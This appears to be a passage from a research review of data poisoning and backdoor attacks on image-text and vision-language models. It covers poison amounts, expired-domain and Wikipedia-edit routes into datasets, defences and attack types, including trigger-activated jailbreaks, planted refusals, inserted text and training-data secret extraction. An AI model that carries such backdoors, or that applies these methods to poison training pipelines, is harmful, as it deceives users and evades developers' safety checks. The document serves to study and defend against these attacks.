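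All of these experiments used text models and simple behaviours: gibberish, a change of language, or compliance with a request the model would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data, and whether pretraining backdoors would survive the later fine-tuning that commercial models go through. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a text model and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share of the data, but the model never learned their more complex backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples.

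### From 3 million pairs to 400 million

As of October 2026, there appears to be no 2026 test of whether the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as clean data is added in image-text training. The case for applying this claim to large contrastive models rests on small CLIP experiments and an analogy with text.

In Carlini and Terzis's main experiment, 300 poisoned pairs made up 0.01% of the 3 million pairs in the dataset. They would make up only 0.000075% of a dataset the size of the original CLIP's, which had 400 million pairs, and nobody has tested whether the backdoor would work at that rate. The 75-pair backdoor began to weaken between 0.0075% and 0.00375%. If there is a threshold in that range, the attacker would need between 15,000 and 30,000 pairs in the larger dataset instead of 300.

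The gaps between poisoned pairs would also be much longer. With 1,024 pairs in a batch, one of the 300 poisoned pairs appears about every ten batches when a model trains on 3 million pairs. With 400 million pairs, one would appear about every 1,300 batches, giving the model far more time to forget what it learned from the last one.

The analogy with text is also imperfect because the two kinds of model learn differently from a poisoned example. A language model learns by predicting each token, so each poisoned document in the gibberish experiment gave it 400 to 900 chances to learn what follows the trigger. A contrastive model matches one caption with one picture, in both directions, each time it sees a poisoned pair. However, large encoders may learn exceptions more easily than the small ones that researchers have poisoned so far. It seems safer to treat 300 pairs as a possible threat to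 a large model than to assume that the clean data will dilute them, but this is a judgement about risk, not an experimental finding.

### Amounts reported for different attacks

Studies of vision-language models tend to describe the amount of poison as a rate. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports 97% attack success at a poisoning rate of 0.2%, using a trigger designed to work on unfamiliar kinds of images and text. *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports 60% success with clean-label poison at a rate of 2%, and nearly 80% at 4%.

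*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a patch backdoor that worked every time when 1% of examples were poisoned and never at 0.1%. This result is equally consistent with a threshold in the poisoning rate and a threshold in the number of poisoned examples. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, for instance, 0.1% would be only ten.

The table gives the smallest effective amounts reported for several attacks.

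| Attack | Model and training stage | Amount of poison | Reported result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted poisoning of one picture | CLIP, pretraining on 3 million pairs | 3 pairs (0.0001%) | 40% success | Carlini and Terzis |
| Image patch | CLIP, pretraining on 3 million pairs | 300 pairs (0.01%) | 50% success | Carlini and Terzis |
| Text trigger | CLIP, pretraining on 1 million pairs | 50 to 75 pairs (0.005% to 0.0075%) | Target in top five for over 80% of queries | Yao and colleagues |
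| Trigger for unfamiliar images and text | OpenFlamingo and similar models, instruction tuning | 0.2% | 97% success | Liang and colleagues |
| Image patch | LLaVA-7B, fine-tuning | 1% | 100% success | *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* |
| Clean-label poison | LLaVA-1.5-7B, fine-tuning | 2% | 60% success | Guo and colleagues |
| Trigger phrase, gibberish | Text models up to 13 billion parameters, pretraining | 250 documents (0.00016% to 0.0035% of tokens) | Gibberish at every model size | Souly and colleagues |
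| Trigger phrase, switch to German | GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuning | 50 to 90 examples | Over 80% success | Souly and colleagues |

The rows of the table can't be ranked against each other because they count different results as success: the wrong label for one picture, a boat somewhere in the top five, or gibberish in place of text. The size of a poisoned example also varies. The average poisoned document in the pretraining study was 1,680 tokens long, while an image-text pair may have a caption of ten words. The "smallest effective amount" also depends partly on which amounts the researchers tried.

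The counts also don't include how often the model saw each example. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 passes through the data, so their 300 pairs appeared 9,000 times in total, while the German examples appeared once each.

The choice of trigger can matter as much as the amount of poison. Liang and colleagues found that, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, one short text trigger worked on OpenFlamingo less than 5% of the time, while another of the same length, made of unusual symbols, worked more than 99% of the time. Developers therefore can't assume that poison is harmless below the 1% or 2% in the vision-language rows. One percent of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data would be about 7,000 examples, while the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo needed fewer than 100.

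## How could poisoned pairs or parts get into a real training pipeline?

Outside the laboratory, an attacker's poisoned examples reach the training set only if someone else collects them and doesn't remove them during cleaning. The attacker usually doesn't know which web pages the developer will use.

### From a web page to a trained model

An orchard's website might show a photograph with the caption "apples ripening in our orchard". The site's owner controls the picture and caption, and if the site accepts public uploads or edits, its users may control them too. A crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, visits the site, and a dataset's maintainer extracts the picture's address and caption. The maintainer then drops pairs that look bad. For LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million pairs, this included using CLIP to check that each picture matched its caption.

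Many dataset maintainers publish a list of links and captions instead of the pictures themselves, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Only the maintainer can edit the list, so an outsider can't change a caption once it is published, but the pictures stay on their original websites. A developer who trains on the list downloads whatever is at each address that day, perhaps years later, so whoever controls an address by then can choose which picture goes with the caption.

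The developer can filter the downloaded pairs again and remove duplicates before pretraining. An attacker doesn't control these steps and can only supply pairs that will pass them. After pretraining, the same developer or another team adds a connector to the encoder and trains the model on instruction data. The connector and the data often come from outside too, so their suppliers have a chance to change the model at a stage the web pages' owners can't influence.

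### Buying expired domains

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied the delay between compiling a list of image links and downloading the images. Website owners rent their domain names, so if an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and put a different picture at the old address. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer who compiled the list and the developer who downloads the images see different content at the same link.

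In 2022, they looked up every domain in ten datasets and counted the images hosted on domains that had expired and were for sale. At July 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images. The table gives figures for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
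| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |

The paper's main text gives somewhat higher shares for $1,000, from 0.02% to 0.79%. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year.

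To find out whether anyone still downloads these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, returning an error instead of a picture. They counted only visitors who requested at least 90% of a dataset's links to those domains, and still found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

An attacker who owns 40,000 of a dataset's images can replace the pictures but not their captions. To get a photograph labelled "apple", the attacker has to find links for sale whose captions already mention apples. The researchers tested this on a local copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten false labels, they took 1,000 buyable links with the label in the caption and replaced all the pictures with a single unrelated one. A CLIP model trained on the altered dataset gave six of the ten pictures the false label. A second attack targeted the safety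 filter of Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image generator, using captions that the dataset's own metadata marked as unsafe. Nine of ten harmless pictures were then classified as unsafe. The domains for each attack cost at most $1,000 in total.

This targeted poisoning was done at the scale of the original CLIP, with 0.00025% of the data poisoned for each picture. It shows that 1,000 poisoned pairs can still work among 400 million clean ones. But the researchers tried only one amount of poison and no trigger, so the number of pairs a backdoor needs at this scale is unknown. All 20 attacks also shared a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown too.

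### Checksums and what they cost

The proposed fix is a checksum, or cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. The maintainer publishes one for each picture, and the downloader discards any picture whose code doesn't match. This keeps out every picture swapped after the maintainer computed its code, but not pictures that were already poisoned by then.

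Requiring each picture to match its original code also throws away a lot of good data, because websites often resize or recompress their pictures. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million, a third of the original dataset, matched their original codes. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of the data, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match the old code.

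The paper's conference reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. Their survey found two exceptions, FaceScrub and PubFig, both small collections of faces, but most of the download scripts for those two ignored the checks.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets added checksums, including Conceptual Captions, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to verify checksums to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. LAION-400M's maintainers left the check optional, which the researchers think is because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Three more web-scale datasets (Multimodal C4, OBELISC and Falcon RefinedWeb) were released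 without checksums in 2023, after the first version of the paper.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* still listed LAION-2B and COYO-700M as vulnerable to poisoning through bought domains. The NSA wrote this guidance with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Well-known image-text datasets thus still reach developers as lists of links, and any checksums help only developers who choose to use them.

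A company that crawls the web itself doesn't use a published list of links, so an attacker has no such list to choose targets from. But the NSA considers crawled data riskier overall, because no curator has looked at it and there is no trusted original to compare it with.

### Timed edits

Buying a domain gives an attacker lasting control of a page, but Wikipedia editors often undo malicious changes within minutes, so an attacker there needs good timing. Developers who train on Wikipedia mostly use the complete copies it publishes twice a month. Copying the English edition takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker can use public records to predict, to within about 30 minutes, when most articles will be copied. A malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in the published copy even if an editor removes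 it soon afterwards.

The researchers used 18 months of Wikipedia's editing history, and made no edits themselves, to estimate that about 32% of reverted edits last more than an hour and that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more exposed than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Bans and limits on how fast one person can edit would keep a real attacker well below these shares, but an attacker targeting only a few articles could try repeatedly.

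This route is less certain for image-text models. Some link lists include many pictures from Wikipedia articles, but the estimate covers edits to articles, and nobody trained a model on the result.

Carlini and colleagues estimate that Wikipedia could protect 89.5% of its articles by copying them in random order, if the process took 24 hours. They also estimate that holding each copy for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither measure works against a change that looks fine to a human editor.

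### Instruction data, user content and ready-made parts

Instruction datasets are a smaller target. Developers often get them from public hubs such as Hugging Face, where people share datasets and models. Whoever uploads a dataset controls its images, instructions and responses, so an attacker doesn't have to look for suitable captions, as the buyer of a domain does. Someone who takes over the account behind a popular dataset gets the same control.

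Checksums work better for instruction datasets, which are usually fixed collections of files rather than lists of links whose contents can change. The NSA recommends that the creator cryptographically sign the original data and that anyone who revises it sign the revision. A developer can then see who changed what, but signatures don't help if the creator poisoned the original data.

Attackers can add poisoned data without buying or hacking anything if a developer trains on user-contributed content, such as public image uploads, captions, and corrections that users send to a product. The NSA advises treating user feedback as strictly as training data.

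A ready-made encoder or connector can bring in a backdoor even if the buyer's own data contains no poisoned examples. The connector attack by Wang and colleagues works this way. A checksum confirms only that the file is the one the supplier posted. The NSA therefore wants suppliers of pretrained models to certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data. This guarantee is weak because a supplier could sign it honestly without having checked the data carefully, or could lie.

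### What ordinary filters stop

LAION-400M's filter compared pictures with their captions before the list was published. A picture that an attacker swaps in later is checked only if the developer runs a similar filter after downloading. That filter would probably catch a picture of a dog with a caption about apples. Removing duplicates would also weaken the attack, since the LAION-400M experiment used 1,000 copies of each picture. Carlini and colleagues report neither step, so their success rates may overstate how well the attack would work against a developer who cleans the data after downloading it.

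An attacker who expects this cleaning can vary the copies or choose pictures that match the captions better. Duplicate removal is even less effective against the patch backdoor, because the attacker puts the trigger on many different photographs.

A filter built to remove broken images and irrelevant captions may pass a poisoned pair with a sharp photograph and a sensible caption. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that measuring a pair's quality is different from measuring its malicious influence on training. Their filter, *TraceGuard*, is one of several that researchers have designed to catch deliberate poison. They also describe filtering as an arms race, because attackers can optimise their poison against each new test.

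Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a pair only if it appears on many websites, and the NSA repeats this advice. This would make poisoning harder, but it would also throw out the orchard's apple pictures and most others that exist in only one place. The NSA also recommends adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but the scaling experiments by Souly and colleagues on text models give little support for that.

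### Attacks outside the laboratory

To check whether anyone had already bought domains to poison a dataset, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed owners and begun serving different images. In Conceptual Captions they found one genuine match, which belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements. In LAION-400M, 175 million images had changed by April 2022, too many to inspect, so they checked a few thousand of the domains involved and found nothing malicious. Their data end in August 2022, and they could have missed a small attack.

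More recent reports concern text systems. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, researchers have described a coordinated attempt by the pro-Russian Pravda network to get chatbots to repeat propaganda, and later work found popular chatbots citing sites linked to it. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes an incident in which false posts led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. AI systems can use pages they have just found through a search, so neither the citations nor the false summary proves that planted content changed any model's training.

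None of these reports confirms that anyone has poisoned a deployed multimodal model. This is only mildly reassuring, because users would not notice a backdoor that nobody had triggered.

The evidence that people want to poison AI systems is much stronger. The false posts came from a movement that grew quickly in 2026. AdNews reported in August that r/poison, a Reddit group created in January, had 46,000 followers. Poison Fountain, another project that started in January, gives website owners links to hide in their pages so that crawlers collect poisoned data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes its stated aim, "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". He also repeats a claim by *The Register*'s anonymous source that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

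Poison Fountain's data are faulty code meant for language models, so it does not directly threaten image-text training. It also aims for general damage, which is probably harder to achieve than a narrow backdoor because large models tolerate a lot of random error. Nightshade, which artists use to alter their pictures before posting them, is closer to the multimodal case. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that companies' filtering makes commercial models hard to poison, and that specialised systems in hospitals and banks may be easier targets because they use narrower datasets and fewer checks. This is plausible, but the article offers no measurements.

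### Official guidance and law

In its guidance, the NSA recommends that maintainers publish a checksum for every item, download the data again periodically, and remove or flag anything that has changed. It also recommends that developers check each item as they download it and discard any that fail. It advises organisations that can't vet crawled data not to use it until there is some way to establish trust. The NSA acknowledges that nobody can yet prescribe a precise method for filtering poison out of data at web scale. The guidance is not compulsory, and in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only encourages organisations to review it.

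The EU's AI Act requires protection against poisoning, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once the rules for these systems apply, Article 15(5), as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, will require providers to have measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data and pretrained components. The article doesn't mention checksums, set a maximum poisoning rate or specify a test. It covers an image-text model only as part of a high-risk system, so a company that builds an encoder into recruitment software has a duty under Article 15, but one that publishes the encoder for general use may not.

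## What can poisoned instruction data make a vision-language model do?

An attacker who supplies some of a vision-language model's instruction data can train it to output almost any text, because the model learns to generate the responses in that data. In a contrastive model, a false caption can only shift the vectors that represent images and text.

### How a poisoned example enters the loss

Each instruction example is a triple of an image $x$, an instruction $q$ and a response made of tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$. Training lowers the next-token loss,

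$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{\log p(r_1 \mid x, q) + \log p(r_2 \mid x, q, r_1) + \dots + \log p(r_n \mid x, q, r_1, \dots, r_{n-1})}{n}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives a token, based on everything to the right of the bar. The loss is small when the model gives each token of the response a high probability, given the image, the instruction and the response so far. The formula is the same whether the response is honest or not.

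Suppose a clean triple contains a photograph of a dog, the instruction "Describe this picture" and the response "A dog runs across a lawn". The poisoned version adds a small patch to the photograph and changes the response to "A dog runs banana across a lawn". If 1% of such examples are poisoned, a model that ignores the patch does best by giving "banana" a probability of 1% after "A dog runs". Its loss at that word is then $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$ in every poisoned example. A model that uses the patch can predict the right word with or without the patch, so its loss there falls towards zero. Because ordinary training reduces this loss, it pushes the model to learn the backdoor.

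*TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) defines the loss as the average over clean triples plus the average over poisoned ones. Taken literally, this formula gives the two groups equal weight whatever their sizes, so at a poisoning rate of 1%, each poisoned triple counts 99 times as much as a clean one. A developer who instead averages over all triples together gives each the same weight, so an attack that works under the paper's formula may need far more poisoned data.

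A vision-language model writes free text, so an attacker can change one phrase in an otherwise correct answer or make the model comply with a request it should refuse, whereas a poisoned classifier can only return a different label from its list. This wider range of outputs also makes an attack's success harder to define. Some researchers look for an exact string in the output, while others measure how close its meaning is to the target, so a 90% success rate may mean different things in different studies.

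### Refusals and inserted text

A fixed refusal is probably the easiest behaviour to plant. Every poisoned response is the same sentence, so the model only has to learn to produce it when the trigger is present, whatever the picture shows. This may be why the refusal backdoor in *BackdoorVLM* succeeded every time. Users who saw such a refusal might well blame an over-cautious safety filter.

TrojVLM has the harder aim of making the model insert a chosen word, sentence or web address into its answer when a picture contains the trigger, while still describing the picture correctly. The trigger is a pattern of about 20 by 20 pixels. In the training data, the attacker leaves the instructions unchanged and inserts the target text at random positions in the correct responses.

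Lyu and colleagues found that using the next-token loss alone often damaged the rest of the answer. Some captions repeated the target text, and others contained nonsense such as "eating a spoon". The researchers added a second loss term that rewards similarity between the vectors of each predicted token and the correct one. The next-token loss depends only on the probability of the exact word in the response, whereas the added term gives some credit for a word with a related meaning.

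TrojVLM tests its attack on captioning and on questions about pictures, mainly with BLIP-2, an open model, and trains only the model's connector. It is a training-level attack, because the attacker has access to all the training data and runs the training. The results show what the supplier of a tampered connector could do, but they are much weaker evidence of what someone could do by uploading a few hundred triples.

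Lin, Jin and colleagues later extended TrojVLM to several targets in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026). The extended version succeeded 97.6% of the time on targets that had appeared in the poisoned data. They counted a caption as a success if its meaning was close enough to the target, which is a looser test than TrojVLM's requirement of the exact target text.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes VLOOD, a follow-up attack, as a way to backdoor a model using data from a different source than the model's original training set. The dissertation's abstract also attributes this ability to TrojVLM, but the TrojVLM paper assumes access to all the training data. VLOOD suits an attacker who downloads a finished model, retrains it on whatever pictures are available and uploads the result. The attacker still has to run the training, because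 VLOOD uses a custom loss.

### Dropping safety limits and swapping concepts

Safety training makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests. Poisoned examples can undo this for inputs that contain a trigger, while the model still refuses harmful requests without one. ImgTrojan, which Liang and colleagues cite as a demonstration of jailbreaking through fine-tuning data, replaces the captions of some training images with jailbreak prompts, which are texts written to get around a model's safety training. Giving the model a poisoned image can then have the same effect as giving it the jailbreak prompt. This is a data-level attack, and it usually benefits the user who asks the harmful question, since that user can also supply the image.

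The Llama experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a few dozen poisoned examples might be enough. But those experiments used a trigger phrase, and a model may need more examples to learn a visual trigger.

Poisoned instruction data can make a model report an object that isn't in the picture. Liang and colleagues trained models to describe any picture containing a trigger as though it showed a banana, then repeated the attack with "chair", "drugs", "bomb" and "weapon". On COCO, the success rates for all five targets were between 96.3% and 96.8%.

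These attacks put the same object into every triggered picture. An attacker who wants the model to call dogs cats without mislabelling other animals needs it to recognise both the trigger and the dog. This extra condition may help explain why concept swaps succeeded less often than refusals in *BackdoorVLM*. Shadowcast, another poisoning attack, makes a model confuse two concepts without any trigger.

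### Driving decisions

A wrong caption does little harm until somebody acts on it, but a vision-language model used for driving may respond with an instruction to brake or accelerate. BadVLMDriver, which Liang and colleagues cite as evidence of risk in autopilot systems, attacks such models using a physical object in front of the camera as the trigger, instead of pixels added to a file. A roadside object is a practical trigger because the attacker doesn't need access to the car's software once the backdoor is in place.

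The trigger also has to work in bad weather and from a moving vehicle, and digital triggers vary greatly in how reliably they work under such conditions. Liang and colleagues tested captioning on images corrupted with noise, motion blur, altered brightness or snow. A faint noise pattern spread over the whole picture still worked 95% to 100% of the time. A trigger hidden in the picture's broad patterns of light and colour worked 50% of the time with motion blur but only 3% with snow.

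Neither result transfers directly to real driving. An object placed on the pavement can't cover a car's whole view with a noise pattern, and a caption is not a steering command. A driving system may also check the model's output against radar or fixed rules, so a high success rate on the model alone would overstate the chance of a crash.

### Revealing training data

The attacks described so far change what a model does with new inputs. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a poisoning attack that instead makes a model reveal a secret that another person put into its training data. The attacker has never seen the secret and needs no trigger.

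Suppose a hospital trains a model on scanned medical forms, with questions such as "What is this patient's Social Security number?" and the correct answers. The attacker adds decoys, which combine the same form and question with random numbers. In the training-level version, the attacker then changes the sign of the loss on the decoys:

$$\sum_{\text{clean}}\mathcal{L}(y_i \mid x_i)\;-\;\alpha\sum_{\text{decoys}}\mathcal{L}(s'_j \mid x)$$

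Here $x$ is the form and question, $s'_j$ is a wrong number and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the attack. Training makes the wrong numbers less likely, while training on the hospital's own record makes the true number more likely. The model then has a low loss on the true number and a high loss on similar numbers. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so a hundred wrong numbers can matter only if the model generalises from them to numbers it hasn't seen.

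An attacker who controls only the data can't change the sign of the loss, so ordinary training on the decoys would make the wrong numbers more likely, the opposite of what the attacker wants. Al Mamun and colleagues get around this by placing a short string of tokens before the question in each decoy, computed so that ordinary training changes the weights in roughly the direction that the reversed loss would have. Computing the string requires a substitute model with the same architecture as the victim's, which is realistic when the victim fine-tunes a well-known open model but not when the architecture is secret.

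The data-level version was tested on three open vision-language models, with 100 secrets and 100 poisoned examples for each. Without poisoning, the models revealed between 1% and 7% of the secrets. The table shows the share of secrets that the poisoned models would reveal with at least a given probability each time someone asked.

| Model | Probability above 10% | Above 30% | Above 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
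| InstructBLIP-4B | 91% | 90% | 83% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 96% | 94% | 88% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98% | 97% | 90% |

The 98% that Al Mamun and colleagues report in their text is the best model's result at the most lenient threshold. A secret with a 10% probability has about a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten attempts. The attacker would also see wrong numbers among the answers and would need a way to tell which was right.

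The attack used a lot of poison. With 100 examples for each of 100 secrets, the attacker contributed 10,000 of the 200,000 training examples, or 5%. The share was 4.8% if the 10,000 came on top of the 200,000, and about 4.5% if the dataset had 224,000 examples, a figure the paper also gives. For a single secret, 100 examples would be only 0.05%, but the vision-language experiment targeted all 100 secrets together, so it doesn't show whether one secret would leak with so little poison.

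Adding more poison doesn't necessarily strengthen the attack. In a single-secret test on GPT-2 Small, a text model, 50 decoys raised the secret's probability to 9% and 100 raised it to 44%, but the attack was weaker with 500 or 1,000. Al Mamun and colleagues attribute this to the loss on neighbouring numbers rising too far. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's training settings might struggle to choose the right amount.

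Two other features of the test favour the attacker. The models trained for 20 passes over the data, which gave them many chances to memorise each secret, whereas Lin and colleagues used one pass when they followed LLaVA's official settings. The attacker also had each patient's form with just the secret removed, although the paper's general description assumes only that the attacker knows the format of the records. An insider could plausibly have such a form, but an outsider probably would not.

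Al Mamun and colleagues also tested federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model and exchange updates instead of data. In vision-language models, one malicious participant out of ten exposed 86% to 100% of the other participants' secrets. That participant controlled its own training, so it could use the reversed loss.

Differential privacy, a common protection against data leaks, limits the influence of any single record by clipping its gradient and adding noise. It stopped GPT-2 Small from producing the secret directly. Al Mamun and colleagues then ranked candidate numbers by how sharply the loss rose around each one, and the true number came first at the two lowest noise levels. They conclude that differential privacy as currently deployed does not defend against the attack, but the privacy budget, ε, was infinite at those noise levels, so there was no formal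 guarantee to break. With finite budgets of 10 to 500, the true number ranked only in the top 50 or top 100, though the model's predictions were also much worse. The ranking also requires the loss on each candidate number, which many public services don't provide.

### Changes of image style and question

An attacker usually doesn't know which pictures and questions a model will receive after training. To test how much this matters, Liang and colleagues used an image generator to turn training photographs into Expressionist or Realist pictures. They trained OpenFlamingo on these pictures, with 5% of the data poisoned, and then tested the triggers on ordinary photographs.

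The table compares success rates on COCO for a small patch of noise and for the faint pattern spread over the whole picture, as the share of restyled pictures in the training data rises.

| Restyled share | Patch, Expressionist | Patch, Realist | Whole-picture pattern, Expressionist | Whole-picture pattern, Realist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 92.6% | 86.0% | 99.3% | 98.9% |
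| 98% | 87.6% | 44.5% | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| 100% | 7.7% | 14.3% | 99.2% | 98.4% |

The patch fails almost completely when every training picture is in the wrong style, but it works much better when even 2% of the pictures are ordinary photographs. A real instruction dataset is likely to contain plenty of these, so a developer shouldn't count on a mismatch in style to disable a patch.

Changing the questions mattered less. Liang and colleagues had a language model shorten or expand the training questions, again with 5% of the training data poisoned. On photographs from Flickr30K, triggers made of rare letter combinations or symbols succeeded at least 97% of the time. Writing the question in Shakespearean style worked as a trigger only 13% of the time after expansion and 24% after shortening. This trigger had also done poorly when the training and test questions matched, because the style is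 hard for a language model to distinguish from normal variation in wording.

Liang and colleagues summarise such results with a score, which is the trigger's success rate on the user's data divided by its success rate on the attacker's, with a maximum of 1. Their printed formula swaps the two rates, which would give a perfect score to a trigger that stopped working on the user's data, but the scores in their tables match the definition given here. Because the score is a ratio, a weak attack can still score well. The Shakespearean trigger, for example, scores 0.93 with a success rate of 24%.

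Liang and colleagues' improved attack places semi-transparent yellow ovals over the parts of a picture that matter most to the model's answer. Its average score across three models and both styles was 0.68, up from 0.32 for the patch. The simple existing whole-picture pattern scored 0.99, so the improved attack was considerably less general. Liang and colleagues prefer the improved attack because it is less conspicuous. A second version of it, which also adds symbols to the question, scored 0.83.

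They also ran a more realistic test with 350,000 training examples from mixed sources. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, 700 of those were poisoned.

| Attack | COCO, 0.2% poison | Flickr30K, 0.2% | COCO, 1% | Flickr30K, 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-picture pattern | 99.5% | 98.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Small patch | 81.3% | 64.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Light-and-colour trigger | 76.5% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 99.3% |
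| Yellow ovals | 95.3% | 94.3% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| Yellow ovals and symbols | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

The paper's headline claim of over 97% success at 0.2% holds for the version with both ovals and symbols, but the ovals alone fall slightly short. These numbers are worrying because 0.2% is a low rate for this field and the dataset is large. However, the models are small. OpenFlamingo's language model has about 1 billion parameters in these tests, compared with 7 billion in most other experiments on vision-language models and far more in the largest commercial systems.

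### How much of the model training can change

When Liang and colleagues tried the same attacks on LLaVA, none succeeded more than 3.2% of the time. In this test, training could change only about 3 million of LLaVA's parameters, compared with just over 1 billion of OpenFlamingo's. The researchers suggest limiting the number of trainable parameters as a defence.

Other experiments suggest that advice is too simple. Al Mamun and colleagues poisoned LLaVA-1.5 using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Lin and colleagues also used LoRA, on a newer version of LLaVA, and TrojVLM trains only the connector. Which weights a developer trains may matter as much as how many. Training very few might prevent some attacks, but the model would also have less capacity to learn the intended task.

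A frozen encoder also makes the attack harder because training can't make it more sensitive to a trigger that barely changes its output. VL-Trojan, an earlier attack by several of the same researchers, optimises the image trigger so that the encoder gives poisoned pictures vectors distinct from those of clean ones. The attacker needs an encoder to compute the trigger, but can download the same one as the developer if it is public.

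### Choosing the output after training

In all these backdoors, the attacker must choose the target before the victim trains the model. Lin and colleagues removed this restriction in August 2026 with what they call a programmable backdoor. Each poisoned example has a different small picture pasted into one corner, and its caption describes the small picture instead of the main one. The model can't succeed by memorising one trigger and one response, so it learns to describe whatever is in the corner.

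After training, the attacker picks a new caption and finds or generates a picture that matches it. Pasting that picture into the corner of an input image activates the backdoor. The attacker can also disguise the picture as faint noise or a meaningless-looking patch, computed so that an encoder gives it nearly the same vectors as the original.

The attacker supplies poisoned pairs but doesn't run the training or see the victim's weights, so the attack requires less access than TrojVLM. To make a disguised trigger, the attacker needs a public encoder as a stand-in for the victim's. The limited access may hinder the attacker less than it seems, because LLaVA's own encoder is public and stayed frozen during training.

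The visible trigger succeeded 92% of the time on LLaVA-1.6 with pictures and targets absent from the poisoned data. Disguised triggers succeeded 86% to 88% of the time, although a fainter version of the noise reached only 69%. The multi-target version of TrojVLM scored 0% on new targets. The patch and the stronger noise succeeded somewhat less often on two other open models, Qwen3-VL and MiniGPT-v2, at roughly 78% to 86%.

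The 92% result for the visible trigger is hard to attribute entirely to poisoning, because a clean model shown the same pasted pictures gave the target caption 43% of the time by describing what was there. Clean models responded to the disguised triggers no more than 2% of the time, so those results are better evidence that poisoning created a new behaviour.

Lin and colleagues simulated an attacker with no suitable picture by generating an image for each of 200 captions from an existing dataset. The disguised patch succeeded 89% of the time. However, the captions all described scenes that a picture can show. A web address, a false claim about a company or an instruction to another program would be harder to turn into a picture, and none of these tests covers such targets. The experiments therefore don't fully support the phrase "arbitrarily controlled" in the paper's title.

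The clean training set was also small, at 3,500 captioned pictures, and the thumbnails in the corners of the poisoned photographs came from a pool of 1,000. A model probably needs to see many different thumbnails to learn a general rule, and the results don't show how many it would need in an instruction dataset of several hundred thousand examples. Each poisoned pair is easy for a person to spot, because its caption describes only the thumbnail. Lin and colleagues leave a version with correct captions to future work.

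## Can poisoned pairs look correct to a human reviewer?

A careful reviewer would catch much of the poison described so far, such as a picture of a dog captioned as a basketball game. Clean-label poison is harder to spot because the picture and text seem to agree, even though the encoder gives the picture a vector that fits something else. This matters most for instruction data, which developers choose more carefully than web pages and is sometimes small enough for people to read.

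### One altered pair

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, made poison of this kind for vision-language models. In one of their attacks, the model mistakes a car's check engine light for its low fuel light. The attacker starts with an ordinary photograph of a low fuel light, $x_d$, and one of a check engine light, $x_o$. A vision-language model captions the fuel light, and a language model rewrites the caption so that it names the light clearly. The attacker then alters the fuel photograph into a poisoned version, $x_p$, by solving

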